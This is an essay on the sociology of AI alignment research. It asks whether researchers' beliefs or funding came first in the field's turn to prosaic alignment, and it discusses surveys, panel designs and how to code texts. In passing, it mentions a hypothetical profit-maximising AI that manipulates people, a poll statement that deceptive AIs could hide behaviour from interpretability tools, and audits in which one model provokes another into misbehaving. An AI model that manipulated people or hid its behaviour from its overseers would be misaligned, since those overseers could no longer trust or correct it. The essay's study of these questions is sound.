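# Measuring whether beliefs or money moved first in AI alignment research

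## What is being timed, and why the order matters

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems, including those more capable than their designers, reliably try to do what their designers intended. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of work on AI safety, defines it in almost those terms. Alignment is difficult because training favours behaviour that scores well on a measure a computer can calculate, and human intentions mostly can't be calculated. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave the example of an automated company that learns to maximise profit. It might sell cheaper goods, but it might also manipulate people and influence government policy, since those can raise profit too.

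AI alignment research began with theory. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) grouped the field's papers and forum posts by the similarity of their titles and abstracts, and concluded that the field originated in work on conceptual foundations. Between about 2016 and 2024, most of the research shifted to experiments on machine-learning systems of the kind companies were already building. Researchers disagree about why. Some say the experiments worked and changed people's minds, and money followed. Others say grants and jobs shifted first, and people's stated opinions followed. The two explanations put the same events in different orders, and many of those events have recorded dates.

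The order affects how much weight the field's present agreement deserves as evidence. If researchers came to favour the newer work because of its results, an outsider can treat their agreement as a rough summary of the evidence. If salaries drew them to it, or drew in people who already favoured it, the agreement partly reflects funders' preferences. A funder that then cites expert opinion to support the next round of grants is counting its own earlier decisions as evidence.

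### Prosaic alignment and agent foundations

The word "prosaic" comes from an essay that Christiano published on 19 November 2016, while he was finishing a doctorate in learning theory. He later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI and then worked at the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021). In the essay, Christiano asked what would follow if someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He called the result prosaic AGI. Prosaic alignment is work on making AI systems do what people intend that assumes developers will build advanced AI with machine-learning methods they already know.

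Christiano thought prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, though his case did not depend on being confident that it would be built. He put the chance at more than 10 percent, which he considered high enough to matter, and thought that whatever people did build would probably share techniques with it. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrived within fifteen years, which was also when he thought prosaic AGI was most likely.

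Christiano also had to show that people could start work before the systems existed. Suppose the right approach depends entirely on some unknown design detail, and the most likely design has probability *p*. Someone who works on that design today has a chance *p* of being right, so waiting until the design is known could make the work at most 1/*p* times as productive. With four equally likely designs, that is a factor of four at most. Christiano believed that the alignment proposals of the day depended only weakly on such details, so the real gain from waiting would be smaller. He did not argue that prosaic alignment would succeed. Some researchers thought it infeasible, and he replied that nobody had a rigorous enough argument for that, and that if they were right, the world badly needed to find out.

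The best-known example of prosaic work is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Ngo (2026), in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, follows the method from toy environments to InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned this way. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

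This kind of work began before it was called "prosaic". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, appeared five months before his essay. It listed five practical research problems about accidents in machine-learning systems, including how to stop a system from causing unwanted side effects. Anyone who dates the turn by searching for the word "prosaic" will therefore place it too late.

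Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual work on idealised agents, done largely without experiments on current systems. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) is its best-known agenda. It argues that good behaviour in tests gives too little assurance about a system smarter than its testers, and that designers also need a formal account of the problem the system solves. It draws an analogy to chess, where someone had to describe the game as a branching tree of moves for a program to search before anyone could justify confidence in a practical chess program. No computer can build the whole tree, but programmers can use the description to understand what their shortcuts approximate.

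One of their open problems was naturalized induction. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction describes an ideal predictor that receives one bit at a time from its environment and guesses the next. It treats every computable process as a possible environment and gives simpler ones more weight. In this theory, the predictor is outside the environment it predicts. A real machine is part of the world, so its hypotheses should cover only worlds that contain it, and nobody knew how to specify that set, how to weigh simplicity across it, or how to score the predictor's performance. Researchers can work on this problem at a whiteboard, without a trained model.

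A person's employer is a poor guide to which of the two kinds of work they do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Fallenstein worked, also had an agenda for advanced machine-learning systems, which Taylor and colleagues (2016) divided into eight research areas. Ngo, who now works on agent foundations, hopes to use that work to align AGI that somebody else has built from ordinary neural networks.

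### Who did the work and who paid for it

Only a few organisations matter for the timing. MIRI is a non-profit research institute whose stated mission is to ensure that smarter-than-human machine intelligence has a positive impact. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are AI companies that employ alignment researchers. OpenAI started in 2015, after DeepMind, and people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic. The Center for Human-Compatible AI is Stuart Russell's academic group at the University of California, Berkeley. The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that has organised conferences on AI risk and received one of Open Philanthropy's earliest grants on the subject.

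Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, so nearly everything of interest happened under the old name. In its press release, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported giving more than $4 billion across all causes since 2014. It has worked closely throughout with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

### Three explanations and the order each predicts

According to the evidence account, researchers tried prosaic methods, the methods did better than expected, and people changed their minds. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Aschenbrenner (2023) argued that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiment rather than sophisticated theory, and he expected the alignment of deep learning systems to go the same way. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) cites audits by the team he leads at Anthropic, in which one AI system tries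 to provoke another into misbehaving and a third grades the outcome. Successive Claude models did markedly better on these audits over six months of 2025.

Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports two more dated changes of mind. In January David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. A month earlier Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. His case counts against the idea that salaries explain everything, since his new belief led him to leave a paid job. But Dalrymple, Garriga-Alonso and Leike are all describing results that came after the turn. Their accounts make it plausible that evidence changes researchers' minds, but they don't show whether it moved the field in,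 say, 2018.

If the evidence account is right, results come first. Private beliefs change next, public statements after that, and grants and jobs last.

The incentive account reverses this order. Ngo (2026), in the opening essay of *What just happened*, argues that the way Open Philanthropy allocated its money shaped what people count as alignment. By his figures, it gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, almost $10 million to university groups and $3.75 million to MIRI. He says he felt the effect himself, and lists the pull of prestige and power among his reasons for joining OpenAI. He also admits a stake in the argument, since he now does the kind of research that he thinks got too little money. He thinks events have vindicated the other side's prediction that AGI would be prosaic, and disputes only the research strategy that people attached to it.

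Money can also change a field's average opinion without changing anybody's mind. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, imagines two newcomers. Alice spends months on a hard problem, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and leaves for governance work. Bob picks an easier problem, produces results, and keeps his funding. If this happens across a few hundred people, those who remain will mostly hold views like Bob's. Statisticians would call this turnover, in which people with different opinions arrive and leave, as opposed to conversion, in which the same people change their opinions. Under the incentive account, stated beliefs change after the money and jobs do, whether through turnover or conversion.

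A later reviewer of Wentworth's essay replied that much of what he objects to is correct prioritisation by tractability, and Wentworth allows that the easy problems might be the right ones. So both sides accept that funders reward visible progress, but they disagree about whether visible progress is good evidence about where to work. A list of who received funding will not settle that disagreement.

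The order also depends on whose beliefs are measured. Ngo quotes Daniel Dewey, then at Open Philanthropy, explaining in 2017 that MIRI received comparatively little because agent foundations "has not gained much support among AI researchers". If that was the real reason, the opinion of machine-learning researchers came before the money, even if the opinion of alignment researchers came after it. Open Philanthropy also disclosed, in its write-up of the OpenAI grant, that Christiano and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who directed the funding. Either side could have changed the other's mind in conversation, leaving no record.

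The remaining possibility is a common cause, an event that moves both beliefs and money. The release of ChatGPT is the obvious candidate. Beliefs may appear to move first, because a researcher can post a new opinion the same evening while a foundation may need months to decide on a grant. But money can appear to move first if a company with new investment starts hiring within weeks and the next survey of researchers is a year away. The order depends on who reacts fastest and who keeps better records, which is one of several reasons why order alone cannot establish cause.

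### Four claims that people run together

Someone who advocates prosaic alignment may mean that it is tractable, so a given amount of work will bring a lot of progress; that it is important, so a lot depends on that progress; or that it is sufficient, so methods of this kind will still work on systems far beyond today's. Or they may only mean that it suits them, because they have the skills for it, enjoy it, or can get a job doing it.

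People hold these claims separately. In 2016, Christiano argued that the work was important and could start at once, but left open whether it would suffice. Leike thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable but describes current work as alignment "on easy mode", because humans can still read and understand what the models produce. His colleague Evan Hubinger draws a similar line in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". If a survey asked Leike and Hubinger whether prosaic alignment "works", their answers would depend on which claim they took the question to be about.

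Suitability causes the most trouble because it can look like belief. An early contributor to agent foundations commented under Ngo's opening essay that the field has little connection to the AI that companies are now developing. He works on it because he loves it, and leaves others to decide whether it deserves money. Anyone who inferred his opinion from his publications would conclude that he believes the opposite. Prosaic work can mislead in the same way. A graduate student who picks a prosaic topic because it comes with a stipend has not learned anything about alignment or deceived anybody.

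The timing question is about belief in tractability. Experiments provide direct evidence about tractability, and this belief should influence a funder who already accepts that the problem matters. Belief in the problem's importance can stay the same while the direction of research changes completely. Even optimists doubt sufficiency, so most of the field can hardly have come to believe in it. Beliefs about suitability respond to jobs almost by definition, so measuring them by mistake would make the incentive account look true regardless of what happened.

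Searching for the word "tractable" does not help much, because it can mean something narrower than the sense that matters here, which is how much progress a given amount of work on the whole problem should bring. When Soares and Fallenstein called their own problems tractable in 2014, they meant that the problems were "concrete and admit immediate progress", open questions that a mathematician could start on that week. They also required the problems to be uncrowded, specific to alignment, and unsafe to leave for future AI systems to solve.

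### The dates that one change of direction leaves behind

A single shift from one kind of research to another can involve nine events, each with its own date. A researcher privately changes their mind, then says so in public. A funder decides to support the topic, publishes a call for proposals, makes an award and sends a payment. The researcher's group hires someone. A preprint appears, and later a conference paper. In real cases, some of these events often don't happen or happen in a different order, and the time between them varies greatly.

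Private changes of mind are the hardest to date. Hubinger published his essay only about a month after writing the original version for colleagues. Around 2018 Amodei wrote a long document on how far computing power alone could advance AI, but by Ngo's account he never released it, so that belief has no public date. Leike was publicly optimistic in 2022. Early in 2025 the behaviour of newer models worried him enough that he wrote an internal memo about it, but he mentioned the memo publicly only in January 2026, after better results had persuaded him that it "didn't age well". A historian relying on his public statements at the time would have concluded that he had stayed optimistic throughout.

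Funders have the same gap between thinking and saying. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, told readers of the Open Philanthropy blog on 6 September 2016 that his views on AI risk had changed over several years and had helped to shift the organisation's approach. By Ngo's account the organisation had made its first AI safety grant in 2015. Set the post against the grant and money comes out ahead of belief, although on Ngo's telling the change of mind preceded both. (Karnofsky was writing about the importance of AI risk and not about which research was tractable, so the case illustrates the lag and nothing more.)

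Even a published text can carry the wrong date. The Alignment Forum, a curated site where much alignment research appears, opened in 2018 and republished Christiano's essay that November. A dataset built from the forum's timestamps would therefore date that essay, the founding text of prosaic alignment, two years late. The forum also gives theorists a faster way to publish. Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical work tends to appear there, while applied work tends to appear as preprints, which usually have to wait for experiments. If a theorist and an experimenter change their minds at the same time, the change will show up sooner in the theorist's output.

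The choice of dates matters. In an invented example, a researcher and a foundation see the same striking experimental result at the start of 2020.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | The researcher privately concludes that prosaic work is tractable |
| April 2020 | The foundation decides to fund such work |
| July 2020 | The foundation publishes a call for proposals |
| November 2020 | The researcher announces the new view in a forum post |
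| January 2021 | The foundation awards the researcher a grant |
| March 2021 | The foundation sends the money |
| June 2021 | The researcher hires an assistant |
| February 2022 | They post a preprint |
| December 2022 | They present the paper at a conference |

In this example, the order depends on which events are compared. The private change of mind came two months before the foundation's decision, so belief appears to lead. The forum post came seven months after the decision, so by that measure money leads. Someone with access only to grant records would probably use the award date instead, which is two months after the forum post and puts belief first again. Someone who counts papers would compare the preprint with the payment and find money ahead by eleven months. The underlying events are the same in all four comparisons: the experimental result led to both the change in belief and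 the funding, and neither caused the other.

Now suppose the researcher had held back the forum post until the call for proposals made the opinion respectable. The stated belief would then have followed the money, even though the actual belief had not. Many disputes about incentives in alignment depend on this difference, and public records contain only stated beliefs.

The errors have a predictable direction. Pairing a late sign of belief, such as a paper, with an early sign of money, such as a funder's decision, favours the incentive account, while pairing an early post with a late payment favours the evidence account. In the invented case, 34 months separate the private change of mind from the conference talk, so a lead of a few months in either direction could come entirely from the choice of dates. It is safest to choose the pair of dates before looking at the data, then check whether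 a different pair gives the same answer.

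## Measuring belief with surveys of researchers

A survey avoids some of the dating problems in the invented example above, because everyone answers the same question within a few weeks, including people who never post their opinions. Dating a change of belief this way requires asking comparable people the same question at least twice, with one round before the change or early in it. Nobody appears to have done that for the turn towards prosaic alignment. The first published surveys in which researchers compare agendas date from 2024, when the turn was largely over, and earlier surveys cover other topics.

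### Surveys that compare research agendas

In spring 2024, AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research itself, posted a questionnaire on LessWrong, a public forum where many alignment researchers write. About 125 people rated how promising they found various research directions, and *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes their answers. The highest ratings went to evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, and interpretability, which studies a model's internal workings. Other prosaic approaches, such as changing a model's behaviour by further training, came next. Plans to have AI systems solve alignment scored lower, and theoretical work scored lowest.

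This is good evidence of opinion among people who read LessWrong and answer questionnaires there. It shows less clearly what they believed about the directions they preferred, because "promising" could mean tractable, important or good for a career, and the same people generally doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment. Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability appeal because they offer quick, measurable and prestigious progress. That explanation favors AE Studio, which works on neglected approaches and expects most of them to fall into the unpopular theory group. But if they are right, the ranking partly measures how well each direction offers that kind of progress.

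There is also some doubt about who answered. AE Studio promised to donate $40 for each eligible respondent and gave away $3,720, enough for 93 people, so about a quarter of the 125 respondents may not have qualified. Stricter exclusions made no significant difference to the main results. The company also surveyed effective altruists, members of a movement that overlaps with AI safety, and concluded that they found AI risk a less promising cause than global health or animal welfare. A commenter on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* with much larger samples from the same movement disagreed. In those samples, global poverty rated only slightly ahead of AI risk, and animal welfare well behind both. There is no larger sample to check the alignment survey against.

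In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked a more precise question. They divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, of whom 53 answered between December 2024 and March 2025. To measure tractability, they asked how strongly people agreed, from 1 to 5, that an extra $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements" in an area. To measure importance, they asked whether solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They multiplied the two average scores to rank the areas. Six of the top ten concerned evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and the top of the list again contained more practical work than theory.

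The wording is close to what is needed to test whether beliefs or money moved first, but the averages depend on very few people. The top-ranked area, which studies how abilities emerge as models grow, averaged 5.00 for importance among three raters and 4.25 for tractability among four, for a product of 21.25. If one of the three had rated its importance 4 instead of 5, the product would have been 19.8 and the area would have come third. With a 3 from that rater, it would have come fifth or lower.

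O'Brien and colleagues also found most respondents through papers that exemplified the listed areas and told them to rate only areas they knew, so specialists were largely scoring their own specialities. A theorist who thought the whole list was misguided could say so only in a text box. The two-year limit also puts slow research at a disadvantage, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Eight areas scored as important but not tractable on that scale, including eliciting latent knowledge, which tries to get a model to report what it knows.

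Another survey, Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), included the statement "Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI", which is close to Christiano's premise that people could build AGI with known methods. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people with papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. On a five-point scale of agreement, safety researchers averaged 3.57, academics 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. But safety researchers made up only 9 percent of the sample, and most of them came from one Cambridge fellowship. All nine averages that Field gives for them are multiples of one seventh (3.57 is 25/7), which suggests that only seven of them answered. Someone can also agree with the statement without favouring prosaic alignment. Ngo, for example, accepts that AGI will be prosaic and works on agent foundations.

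The most recent polls are less useful for dating changes in belief. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion to all sentient beings, started them in June 2026. CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies* included the statement that robust alignment requires intervention during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of general data. In July the group polled a panel of 14 researchers and then the public, collecting 1,444 public votes on 15 statements. According to CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, 84 percent of public voters agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, while the panel's average response was only +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5.

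Neither answer is a judgement of tractability, since a person can want more work on today's tools because they expect those tools to fail. CaML also warns that its panel probably cares more about animals than most alignment researchers do, and that a middling vote could mean either neutrality or uncertainty. One reader told CaML that their answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how CaML defined the terms.

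Interviews deal with ambiguity better, because the interviewer can ask what someone means. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 people, based on a standard list of questions that included what the field should do. Its results are hard to turn into percentages, because some topics didn't come up in every interview. If five people expressed a view, the other twelve did not necessarily reject it. Dating the views is a problem here as well, because most of the interviews took place one to four months before publication, and one took place a year before.

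### What researchers were asked before 2024

Surveys exist from the years when the field was changing, but they cover different subjects. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in September and October 2019, all with papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference. This was nearly the ideal group for checking Dewey's remark that agent foundations had little support among AI researchers, but the survey concentrated on governance and on which institutions the researchers trusted. It also measured how important they thought AI safety research was, and a strong majority said it should have higher priority.

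In August 2020, 75 of 135 invited safety and governance researchers answered a survey about which AI catastrophes were most likely. In May 2021, 44 of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk answered two questions about the probability of losing most of the future's value, one about losing it through too little technical safety research and the other about losing it through AI systems that did not do what their deployers intended. Neither survey included a question about which kind of research would help.

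O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier surveys and found that they covered governance practices or general attitudes to safety, without ranking technical areas. They call their own survey the first to measure expert judgement across a comprehensive set of areas. They overlook AE Studio's ranking from a year earlier, but their claim still supports the impression that nothing similar came before 2024. Outside of surveys, individuals sometimes published their own scores. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, for example, gives agent foundations 3 out of 10 for helpfulness.

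The organiser of the 2021 survey, who worked at MIRI, had predicted in 2017 that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a disaster from unsolved technical problems above 10 percent. In the 2021 survey, 11 of the 19 researchers who named one of those organisations (58 percent) put it above 10 percent. The organiser thought that opinion had probably shifted since 2017, but that the original guess might also have been wrong. Without a survey from 2017, nobody can tell how much of the difference each explanation accounts for.

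### Can any two of them be compared?

The 2020 and 2021 surveys are tempting to compare, but their medians come from different questions, and plotting them together would make it look as if researchers had suddenly become alarmed. The surveys took place nine months apart, went to several of the same organisations and covered similar risks. The median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10 percent in 2020. In 2021, the median answer to the question about AI systems not doing what people intended was 30 percent.

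The difference is much more likely to reflect how the two surveys worked. The 2020 question also covered deliberate misuse, so it should have produced the higher number. But its respondents picked from a list with fourteen options below 10 percent and only two above 90, whereas the 2021 survey let them write any number. The mix of people also differed. MIRI staff were 1 of the 43 people who named an employer in 2020, and 5 of 27 in 2021.

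MIRI's larger share of respondents in 2021 could alone account for about 8 points of the 17-point gap between the surveys' actual means, without anyone becoming more worried. On the 2021 question about AI systems not doing what people intended, MIRI respondents gave a mean probability of 80 percent, and those from other named organisations gave about 28 percent. Weighting those figures by each group's share of respondents gives a mean of 37 percent with the 2021 shares and 29 percent with the 2020 shares.

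The surveys about agendas are further apart than that.

| Date | Who answered | How organisers reached them | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept–Oct 2019 | 524 machine-learning researchers | Authors at two conferences | Governance and trust |
| Aug 2020 | 75 safety and governance researchers | 135 invitations | Likelihood of risk scenarios |
| May 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI risk | About 117 invitations | Probability of losing most of the future's value |
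| Spring 2024 | About 125 alignment researchers | A post on LessWrong | How promising research directions are |
| Dec 2024–Mar 2025 | 53 technical experts | 515 invitations, mostly to authors of key papers | Importance and tractability of 105 areas |
| Published 2025 | 111 AI experts | 1,090 emails | Nine statements about AGI and risk |
| July 2026 | 14 panellists and the public | Invitations and a forum post | 15 statements on alignment |

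Evaluations came near the top in both AE Studio's survey and the one by O'Brien and colleagues, and respondents to both favoured practical work over theoretical work. This agreement is reassuring because the two teams recruited so differently. But they asked different questions of different people less than a year apart, so comparing their results can't show a trend. Surveys therefore show roughly what researchers believed in 2024 and afterwards, but not when they came to believe it.

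### How much opinion must move before a survey notices

Suppose that someone had repeated AE Studio's survey every year since 2016, with 125 respondents drawn at random each time. If half the field held some belief, the standard error of the difference between two waves would be √(0.25/125 + 0.25/125), or about 6.3 percentage points. By the usual 5 percent test, the measured share has to move about 12 points to count as a change. A true change of exactly 12 points would still go undetected about half the time, and the change would have to be nearer 18 points to give the test an 80 percent chance of finding it. (The errors would be smaller if 125 people made up a large part of the field, as they might have in the early years.)

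If belief in prosaic alignment rose steadily from 30 to 70 percent over eight years, or 5 points a year, two surveys would have to be two or three years apart to show a significant difference. Fitting a straight line through all nine annual surveys would place the halfway point to within about seven months either way, provided that opinion really did rise in a straight line. But a foundation's decision could easily come less than seven months before or after a change in belief. All of these figures assume random samples, which none of the real surveys had.

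### Conversion and turnover

Even in a perfect series of surveys, the share of researchers who hold a belief can rise without anyone changing their mind, because people join and leave the field. Suppose 40 of a field's 100 researchers believe that prosaic alignment is tractable. Ten non-believers leave, perhaps for the same reasons as Wentworth's Alice, which raises the share of believers to 40 out of 90, or about 44 percent. Then 110 people join, 88 of them believers, which raises it to 128 out of 200, or 64 percent.

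The same totals could come from a very different history. Suppose the same ten people leave and 110 join, but only 44 of the newcomers are believers (40 percent, as in the original field). To reach 128 believers, 44 of the 50 remaining sceptics must have changed their minds.

| | Mostly turnover | Mostly conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Believers who stayed | 40 | 40 |
| Sceptics who stayed and converted | 0 | 44 |
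| Believers among 110 newcomers | 88 | 44 |
| Believers in the final field of 200 | 128 (64%) | 128 (64%) |

Separate surveys at the start and end would not show whether evidence had persuaded the sceptics, because the results would be identical if believers had replaced them instead.

Turnover is plausible in alignment. Only about 40 percent of AE Studio's respondents had been involved for two years or more, so most had arrived since roughly spring 2022. A post on LessWrong may attract more newcomers than veterans, but even allowing for that, a large part of the field in 2024 had not yet joined in 2018 and so had no earlier views as members to change.

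Turnover is consistent with both the incentive account and the evidence account. A student might read about InstructGPT, conclude that prosaic methods work, and then apply for a job. If 88 students did this, the evidence account would explain the whole rise, with turnover as its mechanism. Alternatively, just as many sceptical students might have applied and failed to get funding. In both cases, each newcomer held the belief before receiving a salary, but the field's average belief changed only after the hiring. To distinguish between these cases, a survey would need to include unsuccessful applicants.

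### How other sciences separated the two

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth "does not triumph by convincing its opponents" but wins because they die and a new generation grows up with it. In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this claim on British scientists' acceptance of evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Among the large majority who accepted evolution by 1869, age was unrelated to how quickly they did so. The few who held out longer were almost ten years older on average. These results give Planck's claim only weak support, since most of the change came from scientists changing their minds during their careers.

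Geology is an even clearer case of conversion. For decades most geologists rejected the idea that continents move. In April 1966 researchers presented magnetic measurements from the Pacific floor that matched on either side of an undersea ridge, as expected if new floor spreads outward from the ridge. Earthquake studies added support in November. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* cites a history that places the change among American scientists between the winter of 1966 and the spring of 1967. No profession replaces most of its members in a few months, so many geologists must have changed their minds.

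A later study dated those changes person by person, using the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to find the year when each began to work on the assumption that continents move. Those who switched by 1963 were on average 19 career years older than those who had not. After 1966 the gap narrowed and then reversed. The study's explanation is that adopting an unpopular theory is much riskier for junior scientists than for senior ones, while a theory that is already winning attracts younger scientists.

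Someone could run the same test on alignment by comparing the job security of early and late adopters. If researchers with secure jobs moved to prosaic work first and those on short grants followed once funding was available, that would suggest that evidence started the change and incentives spread it. The results would be harder to interpret than in geology, where everyone knew which theory was unorthodox. In 2016 prosaic work was respectable in machine-learning departments but contested among alignment theorists, so the risky choice depended on where a researcher worked.

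These precedents may also overstate how often scientists change their minds, because historians study revolutions that succeeded, and it is easier to convince people of something that turns out to be right. A more recent study of the life sciences found a pattern closer to Planck's. After eminent researchers died, their collaborators published less, outsiders published more, and newcomers entered the field.

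### Following the same people

The best design for future surveys is a panel, in which the same people answer the same questions every year. It has to include follow-up with people who leave the field, since their departure is part of what it measures, and a sample of newcomers at each wave. The tractability question from O'Brien and colleagues would work with little change if everyone rated both prosaic work and agent foundations instead of just their own speciality.

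A panel can also detect smaller changes. If 13 of 125 members adopt a belief between two waves and 3 abandon it, the share rises by 8 points. Two separate samples of that size would not be enough to distinguish such a rise from chance. In a panel, the test depends only on the 16 people who switched. If switches in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would occur about 2 percent of the time.

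In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, and asked what they thought of two arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. When the project contacted them again five or six months later, 95 percent replied, which shows that such researchers will answer follow-up surveys. Just over half said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work.

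The follow-up asked people whether their beliefs had changed, which is weaker evidence than asking the original questions again and comparing the answers. People who enjoyed the interview may be reluctant to say that it made no difference. If their answers are accurate, the interview changed half of its subjects' beliefs, which makes it a poor way to measure beliefs without influencing them. A panel would need a fresh sample at each wave to check that repeated questioning hadn't made its members unrepresentative.

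### Asking people when they changed their minds

A panel survey that starts now can't measure what researchers believed in 2018, so somebody would have to ask them to recall it. Geology has a precedent in a survey on the acceptance of plate tectonics, which appeared in 1978, a little over a decade after the change. About as much time has now passed since Christiano's 2016 essay.

A retrospective survey could ask each person how tractable they thought prosaic alignment and agent foundations were in each year since they entered the field. People remember dates better when they can attach them to events, so the form could first ask for the year of their first alignment job, first grant and first paper, and list public events such as the release of ChatGPT. It could then ask what changed their mind, and whether they already held the new view when they applied for that first job. The organisers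 could compare some of the answers with what the same people wrote at the time.

A survey of researchers' past beliefs would have to include people who have left the field. In the turnover example, a survey of current members would find 90 people who were there at the start, 40 of them believers, and would put the original share of believers at 44 percent instead of 40. The error would be much larger if many sceptics had left. Reaching enough veterans would also be difficult. If AE Studio's sample is typical, only about two in five current researchers could describe from experience what the field was like two years earlier, and fewer could describe it in 2018.

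Memory biases survey answers because people tend to recall their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. A researcher who came to believe in prosaic methods in 2021 may sincerely report having believed in them since 2018. Across a whole field, this would hide some changes of mind and make the rest look too early. The wish to give an acceptable answer also makes belief appear to have moved before money, since researchers are more comfortable writing that results convinced them than that a grant was available.

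AE Studio's questionnaire contained a partial check on that second problem, because it asked respondents both what they thought and what they expected the rest of the community to think. They predicted the ranking of research directions accurately, but wrongly expected most colleagues to believe that AGI would arrive within five years. A retrospective survey could ask the same two questions about each past year. People who remember the community changing its mind before they did may have been following it, or they may have been slower to reach the same conclusion from the same results.

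Anonymity would reduce errors caused by embarrassment, but not errors of memory. Both make belief appear to come before money, so a retrospective survey that found belief leading by a few months would be weak evidence that it did. A finding that researchers remembered the job coming first would be stronger evidence, because both errors push the other way.

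## Dating belief from what researchers wrote

People misremember their old opinions, but alignment researchers recorded many of theirs at the time in essays, forum comments, newsletters, podcasts and chat logs, most of which are dated. Someone who reads these records by fixed rules can reconstruct some of what a 2018 survey would have found, had anyone run one. The records show only what researchers said they believed, but hindsight can't have altered them.

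### Choosing the claim, the people and the texts

Before reading anything, the investigator chooses one claim to look for. A suitable claim is that further work on prosaic alignment will bring substantial progress towards aligning advanced AI. "Alignment is hard" is not a usable substitute. Hubinger's essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* recommends research that is nearly all prosaic, including interpretability and deliberately training misaligned models to study them, so a coder who relied on the title would misclassify him. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, came much closer to the claim when he wrote, in a passage that Transformer quotes, that risk is "very elastic to how much people try".

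The investigator then chooses which researchers to study by a rule that ignores their views. The rule might take everyone who had published two pieces on alignment by the end of 2017, or everyone on the staff pages of certain organisations that year. Starting from researchers who are well known today would favour those whose opinions suited the field as it developed, and searching for "I changed my mind" would leave out everyone whose views stayed the same.

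For each person, the investigator collects everything relevant and records when the words were written or spoken, which can be well before publication. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022) is the log of a debate held from 6 to 14 November 2021, but MIRI's blog did not publish it until 2 March 2022. MIRI posted most of the chatroom debates in this series on four websites, so a program that gathers posts automatically could count the same remark four times. Quotation can also misdate an argument. For example, *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) quoted Christiano's essay at length on its tenth anniversary.

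If a copy of a text has lost its date, its references can show the earliest it could have been written. For example, *How hard a problem is alignment?* recommends Hubinger's essay, which he published on 27 November 2025, so the text can't be older than that.

### Coding the texts and checking the coders

Coders mark each text as for the claim, against it, or silent. The written rules have to cover awkward cases. A text counts as against if its author thinks that prosaic methods could work in principle but that people won't get them working in time, since the claim is about the progress that work will bring. A text that describes someone else's opinion counts as silent. In January 2022, for example, Rohin Shah summarized in the Alignment Newsletter (2022) the case for pessimism made by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. Anyone who skimmed the summary could easily attribute the pessimism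 to Shah.

Yudkowsky proposed a good rule for coders. In the published log of the first debate, between him and Ngo, he asked readers not to write "Eliezer's main scenario for this is..." but to say that he had sketched a hypothetical in September 2021. He pointed out that the first wording is an inference about his state of mind, and often a wrong one.

At least two people should code the same texts without consulting each other. Suppose they agree on 80 out of 100. Some of that agreement would happen by luck. If each coder marks two-thirds of the texts silent, a sixth for and a sixth against, they would agree by chance on (2/3)² + (1/6)² + (1/6)² of them, which is 50 percent. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders filled:

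κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a widely used scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, 0.6 is at the top of the "moderate" range. With only 100 texts, the 95 percent interval is wide, from roughly 0.44 to 0.76.

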